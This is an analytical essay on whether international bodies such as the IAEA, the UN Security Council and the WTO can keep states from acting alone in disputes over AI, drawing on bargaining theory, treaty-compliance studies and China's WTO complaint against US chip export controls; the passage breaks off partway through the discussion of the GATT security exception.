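# Whether international institutions can channel AI disputes away from unilateral action

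## How an international body might keep a state from acting alone

Governments disagree about artificial intelligence over many of the issues that have long divided them, including trade, acceptable weapons, responsibility for accidents that cross borders, and who writes the rules. A government with a complaint can take it to an international organisation, or it can act alone. It might use export controls (national rules that forbid or license the sale of goods abroad), sanctions, sabotage or force, or deploy a system before anyone has agreed whether it should. Since 1945, states have built many international organisations, partly to make using them more attractive than acting alone. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether these organisations change what governments do or merely reflect what powerful states had already decided. Anyone who proposes an international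 AI agency, or a treaty limiting AI training, is assuming that such institutions can change what governments do.

An AI dispute is a disagreement between states over the development, sale or use of AI, including the chips and data that go into it. For example, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China objects. The controls are also unilateral action, meaning a step one state takes against another's interests, or to establish the facts in a dispute, without agreement or authority from a shared body. The United States imposed them under its own law and asked no international body for permission. Calling an action unilateral does not imply blame, since a state can act alone lawfully and sometimes with good reason.

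A standing body is an international organisation or forum with continuing members, rules and meetings, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A summit does not qualify, because it ends when the leaders leave. A resolution is a text that a body's members adopt. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-sponsored resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which, like most of the Assembly's resolutions, is a non-binding recommendation. In *International organization*, Thompson and Snidal use the term "international organization" more broadly, for the creation of order in general and for arrangements among private groups as well as governments. The question here concerns bodies whose members are states, although companies hold much of what those bodies need.

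### What members let a body do

Bodies differ most in the powers that their members have given them.

| Power | What the body may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss | Bring members together to state positions and negotiate | The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons |
| Recommend | Adopt texts that urge conduct without requiring it | UN General Assembly |
| Inspect | Gather and judge evidence on whether members keep their commitments | IAEA |
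| Rule | Decide which side is right under agreed law | International Court of Justice |
| Authorise retaliation | Permit members to impose costs on a violator | World Trade Organization (trade measures); UN Security Council (sanctions, force) |

An international body can have strong powers and still lack weaker ones. The World Trade Organization can rule on disputes and authorise retaliation, but it has no inspectors to send into factories. The IAEA inspects, and its board can report a country to the Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone. The Council has the most power on paper. It can bind states, impose sanctions and authorise force, as Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) describes, but any of its five permanent members can veto these actions.

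Commitments also vary in legal weight. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call law hard when its obligations are precise and binding and a third party has authority to apply them. Law is softer when any of these three features is weaker, and governments often prefer soft law. The 2024 resolution is soft in all three respects. But even the hardest arrangement lacks a police force. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), which set out much of the modern case for international institutions, concedes that individual members have to carry out any sanctions themselves. So if an international body restrains a state, it does so mostly by changing what the state knows and what it stands to lose by acting alone.

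### Why rivals miss a bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting, so there ought to be a settlement that each prefers to a fight. Suppose the stronger state would win a prize worth 1 by force with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 0.1 in the fighting, whoever won. Force is then worth 0.7 to the stronger state and 0.1 to the weaker one, so both prefer any split that gives the stronger state between 0.7 and 0.9. Both sides also lose something from sanctions, sabotage and export controls, so the reasoning should carry over to these milder kinds of unilateral action.

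Fearon finds two sound reasons why rational governments would still miss such a split. The first is private information together with an incentive to misrepresent it. A government knows better than its rival how strong it is and how much it would endure, and it gains by exaggerating. Its rival knows this and discounts what it hears. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning hardly changed Berlin's view. In Fearon's model, an announcement that a government can make at no loss to itself does not change what the other side demands.

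The second reason is the commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a deal to a fight but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose each state would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first and 0.35 if its rival did, with costs of 0.1 on each side as before. Each state would then need at least 0.55 of the prize to hold back, and no split can give both that much.

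*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, chiefly from the commitment problem. Fearon is more cautious about pre-emption. Even in 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they did not reason that one side would attack regardless of diplomacy. Fearon thinks preventive motives, where a declining state fights now because it fears what a rising one will do later, have been more common in history. This seems closer to an AI race, in which states worry about where their rival will be in two years.

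### How a body can settle a dispute

Suppose two states have agreed to cap the computing power that either may use to train an AI model, and one suspects the other of exceeding the cap.

A government that asks a rival directly whether it is breaking a limit on AI will get a denial, and it cannot tell an honest denial from a false one. Keohane compares it to a used-car buyer who cannot tell good cars from bad and so refuses to pay a good car's price. Sound deals then fall through along with unsound ones. A secretariat can reduce this problem by giving all members the same unbiased information, which Keohane considers the most important thing international institutions do. Inspectors have less reason to bluff than either party. They may also help a government that cannot prove a fact without revealing its secrets, a problem Fearon describes. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew their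 army was much better than Russia supposed, but they could not prove it without revealing how they planned to win. An inspectorate that reports whether a limit has held, but keeps the details confidential, lets a government prove that it complied without revealing those details to its rivals.

Formal procedures can help by slowing a dispute down. A complaint usually begins with consultations, which the accusing government can point to when people at home demand action. Officials who already know each other can use the time to find out whether the alarm rests on a mistake. Whether the delay helps depends on what the rival does in the meantime. According to Fearon, when Britain proposed a conference to mediate the 1914 crisis, the German chancellor pretended to go along, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may have realized too late that Germany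 needed a stronger warning. A state racing to finish a training run would benefit from a long consultation because it could keep training in the meantime.

A state also has more to lose by acting alone once a shared rule exists. In Keohane's account, a discriminatory tariff stopped being a quarrel between two countries under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, and became a violation with consequences for many other issues. Something similar seems to hold for the use of force. Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize…*, observes that since at least the Gulf War of 1991 states have behaved as if seeking the Council's approval and failing would hurt them. Two explanations both imply that a state that bypasses the Council loses support it could have had. Voeten argues that governments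 and publics look to the Council for political reassurance about where an intervention will lead, and that law and morals have little to do with it. Alexander Thompson, writing about the Council and Iraq, treats approval as a signal, because a powerful state that accepts the Council's constraints gives others some evidence that its aims are limited.

This pressure can change the form of unilateral action without stopping it. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American officials who wanted to protect manufacturers mostly avoided import quotas, which would have broken GATT rules. Instead, they pressed exporting countries into "voluntary" restraints, which took laborious negotiation and left more of the profit abroad than quotas would have. Keohane interprets this choice as a sign that the rules had force, but it is equally a sign of how much a determined government can achieve by working around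 them.

If the dispute goes as far as a ruling, the losing government can tell its public that it is complying with a court, which is easier than admitting that it gave way to a rival. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, argue that such organisations are useful because they centralise activities that members would otherwise carry out separately and have some independence from any one member. That independence makes a ruling acceptable. A government that would be humiliated by a competitor's demand to open a data centre can tolerate the same demand from an agency to which both sides belong. When both parties want an agreement but prefer different terms, a ruling can also settle which compromise they adopt.

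The last mechanism is a government's expectation that it will need the other members' cooperation again. Keohane imagines a government whose nut and bolt makers want an import quota. The government would gain from the quota if that were the only issue. But other members would remember the breach when it next tried to open foreign markets for its semiconductors, so it may hold back. This mechanism doesn't require formal punishment, which GATT members rarely used. By 1984 they had invoked the agreement's provisions for retaliation only once, and ineffectively. The mechanism works better where the institution was hard to build, because a government that wrecks it cannot count on a replacement.

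The threat of later retaliation does not reassure a state that fears elimination or permanent inferiority, because it may have no later chance to repay a betrayal. Inspection also has limits, since a clean report covers only what a rival has done so far, while the state worries about what the rival will do once it is stronger. Powell (2006) thinks that explanations of war based on missing information leave out important features, and argues that even disputes over seemingly indivisible prizes are commitment problems, in which states cannot credibly promise to keep a deal. If the most dangerous AI disputes are of this type, an international body that supplies excellent information may still be unable to resolve them.

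### How the same procedures can sharpen it

A government can change its position more easily after speaking in a closed room than after voting in public with its own press watching. Fearon lists domestic political penalties for such reversals among the ways a leader can make a threat believable, but warns that signals backed by penalties large enough to make them believable may raise the risk of war instead of lowering it. A roll-call vote on, say, autonomous weapons therefore shows where each government stands and makes it more embarrassing to change position.

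If a permanent member of the Security Council is the accused, or protects the accused, the Council may hear the evidence and then be blocked by a veto from acting. The accuser is left with a public grievance and can argue that it tried the proper channel. It is hard to say how often this causes a government to act alone, rather than giving it a justification for something it already meant to do.

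A finding of breach can also let a state that wants to use force present it as enforcement. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously declared Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations and sent inspectors back. The inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and asked for months more. The United States and Britain sought a further resolution to clear the way for force, gave up when France threatened a veto, and invaded in March 2003, citing the Council's earlier resolutions as their authority. Their effort to win the second vote fits Voeten's observation that failing to get the Council's approval harms a state, but the prospect of that harm evidently wasn't enough to stop them. The episode also shows that inspectors can give accurate information to a government that does not want to rely on it.

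A state that expects to lose in one international body can take its case to another, or found a new one with friendlier members, a practice known as forum shopping. Some of the benefits above depend on a single body setting the rules. If two rival bodies set them, each side can comply with the body it prefers and accuse the other side of breaking the rules.

### The realist objection

All this assumes that international bodies have some influence of their own. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, doubt it. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, concludes that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". Mearsheimer argues that the strongest states write the rules to keep or increase their share of power, so when they obey the rules they do roughly what they would have done anyway. He accepts that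 NATO helped prevent a third world war, but as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. He credits the balance of power between the two blocs with keeping the peace.

Two further arguments bear on AI. Mearsheimer points out that the case for institutions grew out of trade and the environment, where a cheated state loses some money and can retaliate the next year. In military matters, one betrayal may be decisive and leave the cheated state no chance to retaliate. States also care about relative gains, meaning who gets more, as well as about whether they come out ahead. A government may therefore refuse a bargain that would benefit both sides because its rival would benefit more. Both arguments will sound right to a government that expects AI to decide military rank.

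In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), Keohane and Martin reply to Mearsheimer that institutionalists hold that, for a given distribution of power and interests, it matters whether an international body exists. They say he has refuted a different claim, which nobody made, that such a body can prevent war whatever the balance of power. They also argue that security concerns strengthen the case for institutions, because if governments assume the worst about each other when they know too little, information is most valuable where the stakes are highest. On relative gains, they answer that a body can help by showing members how the benefits divide. They also ask why major states would put money and reputation into organisations that make no difference. Ruggie, in another reply to Mearsheimer, adds that American policymakers after 1945 pursued institutional aims in their dealings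 with the UN, NATO and European unification, over realist objections. This shows that officials believed in institutions, but not that the institutions worked.

The evidence in Keohane and Martin's reply is suggestive and mostly from outside the security field. They cite Ronald Mitchell's work on oil pollution at sea, where states' compliance depended on the kind of rule. Rules about which tanks a ship must carry cut deliberate discharges dramatically, presumably because tanks are easier to check than discharges at sea. They also cite Martin's study of the Falklands War of 1982, in which members of the European Community imposed sanctions on Argentina at Britain's request. The Community let governments link the sanctions to a separate dispute about budget contributions, and its members acted sooner than the United States or Japan. Mearsheimer dismisses the case because fear of cheating played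 no part in it. The case is also of limited use here because it shows a body organising pressure on a state, not keeping one from acting alone.

The realists' point about stakes seems to be their strongest, but it can be stated in a way that allows for exceptions.

### An inspectorate in numbers

Suppose a state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is secretly breaching an agreed limit. An unanswered breach would do the state 100 units of harm. Acting alone, for instance by sabotage, would do it 25 units of harm whether or not there is a breach. The expected harm from waiting is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is more than 25, so the state acts even though it thinks its rival is probably innocent.

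Now add an inspectorate. Using it costs 5 in delay. It never raises a false alarm, and if there is a breach it finds it with probability d. When the inspectors find a breach, the state acts and pays 25; when they find nothing, it waits, and pays 100 if they missed something. The expected cost is

5 + 0.3 × [25d + 100(1 − d)] = 35 − 22.5d.

If inspectors detect 80% of breaches (d = 0.8), the state's loss from relying on them is 17, compared with 25 from acting alone. If they detect only 40%, the loss from relying on them rises to 26, and the state does better to act alone. The two losses are equal when d is 10/22.5, or about 0.44, so an inspectorate that misses half of all breaches can still be good enough to keep this state from acting at once.

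Mearsheimer's point about security applies here because the threshold depends on the other numbers. If the loss from an unanswered breach is 200 instead of 100, the inspectors must find about 76% of breaches before the state will rely on them. Delay has a similar effect. If the loss from delay is 10 instead of 5, the original threshold rises from 44% to 67%, and if it is more than 17.5, even perfect inspectors are too slow to be worth using. High stakes and fast-moving technology therefore raise the standard an inspectorate has to meet, but they do not rule one out.

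An inspectorate can make unilateral action less or more likely, depending on how strongly the state already suspects a breach. If the state puts the chance of a breach at 30%, it is certain to act without inspectors. With inspectors and d = 0.8, it acts only if they find something, which has a probability of 24%. If the state instead puts the chance of a breach at 20%, it would wait without inspectors, because waiting has an expected cost of 20, compared with 25 for acting. With inspectors at the same d, it would use them, because doing so lowers its expected cost to 13, and it would act on a finding. The inspectorate then leaves the state better informed and better off, but raises the probability of unilateral action from zero to 16%.

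The example treats the rival's conduct as fixed, whereas a real rival might breach less under inspection, hide its work better, or use the delay to finish. It also assumes that the downside of acting is the same before and after the finding. In practice it could shrink because allies join in, or grow because the rival has moved its equipment underground. The example gives the body no way to increase the downside of unauthorised action, yet if disapproval added just 6 to it, the state would wait even with no inspectors. Real inspectors also raise false alarms, which is a serious problem for AI because much of the evidence is ambiguous. Finally, the example covers only one decision, so the state has no later rounds to protect and no fear of what an honest rival may do next year.

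### What would have happened without the body

When a state takes a complaint to an international body and does not act alone, the body may have restrained it, or the state may never have intended to act. Keohane and Martin admit that these explanations are hard to separate, because states build institutions to suit the same interests that drive their conduct, and because institutions rarely change while other conditions stay constant. They suggest studying periods when conditions changed quickly but institutions did not, or regions that faced similar shocks with different institutions. Counting disputes is not enough to show which explanation is right, since the disputes that reach a body may have been milder from the start.

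The test in every case is therefore what the state would probably have done had the body not existed, and the answer is always an estimate. Better evidence includes what the government had prepared before it turned to the body, what it did in similar disputes where it had no body to turn to, and whether its plans changed when a report or ruling arrived. Its own speeches are poorer evidence, since governments have a motive to credit the institution when they wanted to stay out of a fight anyway and to blame it when they wanted one. In the example above, two states wait after the same clean report and look identical from outside. The inspectorate restrains only the one with a 30% suspicion, because the one with a 20% suspicion would have waited anyway.

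## What studies of many disputes show

Political scientists have compared hundreds of disputes, recording which ones went to an international body, or which states belonged to the same organisations, and counting how often force or some other outcome followed. Comparing many disputes evens out accidents, such as an unusually reckless leader in one crisis, but it does not correct for the fact that governments choose which disputes to take to a body.

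### How a body with no effect can look useful

Suppose there are 100 disputes, 60 mild and 40 severe. States act alone in 10% of the mild ones and 60% of the severe ones, whatever an international body does. Governments take 50 of the mild disputes to the body but only 10 of the severe ones, because they prefer to handle those themselves.

| | Mild | Severe | Cases of unilateral action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
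| Taken to the body | 50 | 10 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 18% |
| Kept away from it | 10 | 30 | 1 + 18 = 19 | 48% |

A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that the body cuts unilateral action by more than half, though its true effect is zero. This misleading correlation is called a selection effect, and it arises because the disputes that reach a body differ from those that don't.

Comparing mild disputes with mild ones and severe with severe would remove the false effect, giving 10% against 10% and 60% against 60%, but only if the researcher knows which disputes are severe. Suppose the researcher judges severity from past wars between the two states and gets one dispute in five wrong in both groups. Most of the false effect then remains. Among disputes labelled mild, the rate is 12% with the body and 31% without it, and among those labelled severe it is 32% and 56%.

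The bias can also make an institution look less effective than it is. In *Institutional Opposition, Regime Accountability, and International Conflict*, Chiba and Fang (2014) cite many practitioners and scholars who think organisations tend to step into conflicts already likely to escalate. If the body in the example received the 10 mild and 30 severe disputes instead, and halved the rate of unilateral action in both groups, states would act alone in 24% of the disputes it received and 18% of the others. The body would look slightly harmful even though it had greatly reduced unilateral action.

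### Shared membership and armed conflict

Much of the early research counted how many organisations two states both belonged to and asked whether pairs with more shared memberships fought less. Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom, in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004), objected that this count gives a statistical office the same weight as a security organisation. They sorted organisations by mandate and by how developed their institutions for managing conflict were. Membership in general was a poor predictor of military disputes, but organisations with both a security mandate and developed institutions were associated with fewer of them.

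The theory predicts this result, but states also tend to build strong organisations with partners they already trust, and the statistics cannot fully separate the two explanations. Some later studies of shared membership find less conflict, some find more and some find no difference.

Military disputes between 1950 and 2000 ended sooner when the two sides belonged to more of the same organisations, even after allowing for which pairs of states got into disputes at all. Organisations designed to ease commitment problems shortened disputes, while those that could only reduce uncertainty between the parties did not. This favours Powell's emphasis on commitment over Keohane's view that information is the most important thing institutions supply. The finding may apply less to the period before a fight, because states that have already clashed know a good deal about each other's strength and have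 less to learn from an organisation.

Chiba and Fang asked the narrower question of whether a state that has threatened force over territory holds back if an international organisation opposes it. Their data cover territorial disputes from 1946 to 1995, in 3,880 monthly observations. In 242 of these, the challenger (the state seeking to change who held the territory) made a military threat. In 65 cases (27%) it went little further than the threat, and in 177 (73%) it built up its forces or used them on a large scale. For each threat, they recorded whether an organisation had opposed the challenger before it escalated. They also developed a statistical method to allow for unrecorded factors that might cause both the opposition and the escalation.

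Chiba and Fang used a standard score for democracy to measure accountability, meaning how easily a public can learn what its leaders are doing and remove them. The more accountable the challenger's government was, the less likely it was to escalate against an organisation's opposition. Neither opposition nor accountability reduced escalation on its own.

Chiba and Fang illustrate the mechanism with the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France took their quarrel with Egypt to the Security Council partly as cover for a military operation they already had in mind. After the two countries vetoed a resolution against them, the United States took the matter to the General Assembly, which on 2 November called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. Crowds demonstrated in London, the opposition asked in parliament whether the government would obey, and on 6 November Britain announced a ceasefire. Over the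 same days, a run on the pound, which the American government had helped to start, was undermining Britain's ability to pay for the war. Chiba and Fang think that the UN decision made pressure of this kind possible. A realist would reply that Washington could have attacked the pound without any vote, and we can't tell from this case which view is right.

North Korea, the contrasting example, became more belligerent in early 2013 after two UN resolutions condemned its rocket launch and nuclear test. The statistical result fits both examples, but it is based on 242 threats, and democracies that then met opposition must have made fairly few of those threats of force. It also covers only disputes that had already become military.

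### Claims to land, rivers and the sea

Organisations might also prevent unilateral action earlier, by getting the parties to talk. Shannon (2009), in *Preventing War and Providing the Peace?*, tested this on territorial claims and found that members of organisations with the power to intervene were more likely to attempt a peaceful settlement. The organisations encouraged talks that involved a third party, but not talks between the two claimants alone. They therefore seem to help by providing a broker. If regular meetings built trust between officials, the claimants should also have negotiated more by themselves. However, the study measures attempts at settlement, and a government can attend talks while preparing to act alone.

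Reaching a settlement and carrying it out are separate problems. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (Mitchell and Hensel 2007) lists every territorial, river, and maritime issue that states had submitted to the International Court of Justice or its predecessor by May 2007, to check whether the parties complied. The list supports an article in which Mitchell and Hensel found that institutions did most to produce settlements that states carried out when the institutions took part directly, through binding arbitration or court rulings.

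Selection is hard to rule out here. The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, either for that dispute or in advance. Two governments that agree to go to court over a river have often already decided that they would rather lose the river than continue the dispute. Their compliance then reflects that decision as well as the judges' authority. States determined to keep what they hold tend to avoid the Court, so their disputes don't appear in the compliance figures.

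Nemeth, Mitchell and colleagues studied maritime claims in Europe and the Western Hemisphere from 1900 to 2001. They compared the effects of exclusive economic zones, where the coastal state alone controls fishing and minerals, with those of membership in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets common standards for claims and procedures for disputes. States that had declared zones were better able to settle conflicts in direct talks, apparently because clear rules about who owns what let neighbours manage without a third party. Membership in the convention prevented new claims and brought third parties into disputes. The finding about membership rests on the last years of the period, since states adopted the convention only in 1982 and it came into force in 1994.

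### Trade complaints that end before a ruling

A panel of experts rules on a trade complaint if consultations fail. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Busch and Reinhardt (2000) studied complaints under GATT and the World Trade Organization and found that more than half ended during consultations. Accused governments did better when they refused to settle and litigated, which implies that complaining governments got more from settlements than from the rulings they won.

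This is surprising because the institution had no power to enforce a ruling. Until 1989 an accused government could block the creation of a panel, and until 1995 it could block the adoption of the panel's report. Yet governments made concessions even in cases where they could have vetoed the verdict. Busch and Reinhardt explain this as bargaining in the shadow of the law, in which the prospect of a ruling leads governments to concede before one is issued. If so, a count of obeyed and disobeyed rulings understates what the procedure achieves, because the easier cases settle before a ruling and the remaining defendants are the ones least willing to give way.

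*Estimating a Model of Settlement Bargaining in the World Trade Organization* (2009) reports that disputes involving larger economies are more likely to go to litigation instead of being settled. When a large country faces a small one, litigation is more likely if the small one brought the complaint. In the paper's model, these differences arise because governments compensate each other by adjusting policy, for instance by lowering a tariff, and cannot hand over cash as companies settling a lawsuit would.

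These data include only complaints that governments filed. They leave out governments that skipped the procedure and retaliated on their own, so they show how states behave after they file but little about how many file instead of retaliating.

### Whether treaties constrain or only screen

By the 1990s an influential group of scholars had noticed that states mostly comply with their treaties, with little enforcement. They inferred that breaches are best handled with technical help and clearer rules, and that punishment matters less. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance is high but reject the inference, because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. If several governments agreed to cap AI training at a level above anything they planned, all of them would comply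 without changing their plans.

When a treaty requires a real sacrifice, each member gains more by cheating and so needs a stronger reason to comply. Downs and colleagues argue that the good record of undemanding treaties is therefore no evidence that demanding ones can survive without enforcement. A compliance rate alone is weak evidence of what a treaty has achieved.

The best-known attempt to measure directly what institutions achieve concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A state that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that governments that had accepted the obligation were less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the promise had caused this or whether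 the governments that made it would have kept payments open anyway. Researchers can record some of the relevant differences between governments, such as their countries' trade, but not a finance minister's private determination to keep payments open. If determined governments both sign and comply, a simple comparison attributes to the treaty compliance that would have happened without it.

Von Stein used a statistical model designed to account for these hidden differences. After the correction, the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments. On this reading, the treaty screens governments without changing how they behave.

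Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select states that are likely to comply and change their behavior, so evidence of selection does not show that the treaty had no effect. They also criticized the correction for selection, which depends on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed. They argued that it is statistically inconsistent, meaning that it would not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. In their view, selection explains little of the gap between the two sets of results, and the choice of model explains much more. After they matched states that had accepted the obligation with similar states that had not, the treaty's effect was again substantial and statistically significant.

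Matching can only pair countries on recorded characteristics, so Simmons and Hopkins can't rule out the determined finance minister as an explanation. Von Stein's model addresses that problem, but it relies on assumptions that nobody can check. Selection seems to explain part of the apparent effect of Article VIII, but how much is unclear. Screening would still have some value, because if only governments that mean to comply will sign a demanding agreement, their rivals can infer that intention from a signature.

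### What 224 evaluations found about treaties

Hoffman and colleagues published the widest survey, a meta-analysis, in 2022. They found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties among more than two countries and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the findings in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters and the sea had no measurable effect overall.

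Some treaties seemed to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward and face few consequences for breaking them. The estimate may also be poor, because almost every state has joined that convention and researchers have hardly any non-members to compare with.

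The pooled figures also do not directly measure how large an effect is. To combine outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A small effect in a very large data set can therefore score higher than a big effect in a small one. The trade result may partly reflect the quality of trade statistics, which governments have collected for longer and in more detail than figures on abuse or secret weapons.

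For treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared four design features. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies, showed promise. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Downs and colleagues would have predicted this, and it is discouraging for proposals that rely on reporting alone. But governments choose these features too, and those willing to accept penalties probably intended to comply. The project's definition of enforcement also changed. Its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, used a much looser one that included "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties.

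The finding about oversight likewise need not count against an inspectorate like the one in the earlier example. Oversight can mean a committee that reads members' own reports or a team that takes samples at a nuclear plant, and the team is far more likely to catch a breach.

Effects were larger when researchers measured them from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiation itself influences governments, through socialisation and short-term pressure to conform. Another explanation, based on von Stein's argument, is that governments sign when they are already changing course. The survey also found measurable effects for treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the World Trade Organization, but none for those negotiated through UN agencies. Larger forums tended to produce weaker results, perhaps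 because each additional government needs a concession before it will agree. The survey treats that pattern as only suggestive, and it overlaps heavily with the difference between trade treaties and other treaties.

### How far this applies to AI

Most of these data describe actions that both sides can see, such as troops crossing a border or governments publishing tariffs. A secret training run leaves no such public record, so a government that breaks an AI limit may never face the opposition from organisations that Chiba and Fang studied. Because actions were fairly easy to observe in nearly all of the disputes above, the studies cannot show how quickly an institution's influence falls as breaches become harder to detect.

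The conflict studies also count threats and uses of force, so they would not include an export control or the early deployment of an autonomous weapon. An institution might reduce fighting but leave these milder steps as common as before. It might even make them more common, if governments turn to them because using force now has worse consequences.

The averages cover many pairs of states, often neighbours, whereas the most serious AI disputes involve very few governments, chiefly those of the United States and China. If accountability works as Chiba and Fang suggest, criticism from an international body should influence the US government more than the Chinese government. The United States would then have a reason to avoid the body, because it would be restrained more than China. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements*, a more recent study of defence agreements,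 finds that agreements between two states produce more cooperation when both have extensive ties to the same third parties, and attributes this to policies that have converged. Rivals with separate allies lack that advantage.

The findings on brokers and binding procedures may apply better to AI disputes, because they concern how governments bargain and depend less on the subject of the dispute. Trade disputes are the closest match, because a ban on selling chips is a trade measure and falls under the same procedure as a tariff. But disputes between two very large economies are the least likely to settle early, and a government defending a chip control will invoke national security, which ordinary tariff disputes seldom involve.

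## US chip controls at the World Trade Organization

China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the American chip controls in December 2022. Four years later, no panel has heard the complaint, and both governments have kept adding export controls.

Developers train frontier AI models, the most capable general models at a given time, by running huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel on thousands of specialised chips. This processing power is usually called compute. A developer can partly make up for older chips by using more of them, but pays more for electricity and waits longer. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines that contain American, Dutch and Japanese technology, which gives the US government unusual leverage. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*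 (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the US chip controls as part of an effort to keep companies based in China from getting the compute they need for frontier AI.

### What the United States did and what China claimed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to export advanced chips to China, and officials would normally refuse one. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and limited the help Americans could give to Chinese chip factories. Even a chip from Taiwan could need a US licence if its maker had used American software or machinery. *China strongly criticizes US over its use of national security measures* (Kanth, 2023) reports that China compared this at the WTO to a European writing a story on an American computer and the United States then refusing to allow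 a Chinese edition.

Nvidia responded by designing chips for the Chinese market with connections slow enough to stay just under the limits. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to cover those chips too.

On 12 December 2022 China requested consultations, and the case received the number DS615. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) examines each claim in the complaint. The two most important concern the GATT, one of the WTO's agreements. Article I requires a member to treat every other member as well as it treats any of them, and China argued that American licensing put exports to China at a disadvantage. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports except through duties and taxes, and a licence that officials usually refuse works much like a ban. China also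 invoked Article X, on publishing and administering trade rules fairly, because the US government had told some chip companies that they needed licences before it published the requirement. China brought further claims under the WTO's agreements on investment, services and patents.

Beyond its legal claims, China accused the United States of using security as a pretext for keeping its technological lead. It noted that the American control list covered about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under multilateral agreements.

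The United States agreed to consult but replied that national security issues are "political matters not susceptible to review" in WTO dispute settlement. Russia and Taiwan asked to join the consultations. The United States accepted Taiwan but rejected Russia, citing the invasion of Ukraine. Pagán (2023), the US ambassador to the WTO, repeated the national security objection even in the letter accepting Taiwan's request.

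China revised its complaint in February 2023 and added to it in September 2023 and January 2025, but the case is still at the consultation stage. The US Trade Representative's page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the case as pending and shows nothing after February 2023. China could have asked for a panel 60 days after requesting consultations. The United States could have blocked the first request, but a second would have succeeded unless every member opposed it. The lack of a panel is therefore China's choice, and the likely reasons are the law on national security and what happens after a ruling.

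### How panels have read the security exception

Article XXI(b) of the GATT is a security exception. It lets a member depart from its obligations by taking action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear material, or the supply of arms and other goods to a military establishment, or if the member takes it in time of war or other emergency in international relations.

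Governments disagree about how much of the clause the words "considers necessary" cover. The United States holds that they cover all of it, and that a member therefore settles the matter by invoking the clause. On the narrower reading, a member judges for itself what it needs to do, but a panel decides whether the facts involve nuclear material, military supply or an emergency.

The question came up as early as 1949, when Czechoslovakia challenged American licensing of exports to Eastern Europe. GATT members declined to examine whether the licensing broke Article I and decided, by 17 votes to 1, that the United States had justified it on security grounds. According to Jaffe, no adjudicator has concluded that export controls violate the GATT's main obligations, and governments seem to have preferred to leave the matter vague. But the 1949 vote is an awkward precedent for the United States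 because members judged its security justification.

A panel first interpreted the security exception in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was obstructing Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia argued, with US support, that the panel could not review its use of the exception. The panel disagreed, and said it would determine objectively whether there was an emergency, such as armed conflict or heightened tension or crisis. Russia could define its own security interests in good faith, and the panel would check only whether the restrictions were a plausible way of protecting them. Russia met this test easily because of the fighting in eastern Ukraine, and won. A year later another panel applied the same test to Saudi Arabia's measures against a Qatari broadcaster. It accepted some of them, but saw no link between Saudi security and the refusal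 to prosecute a company that was pirating the broadcasts.

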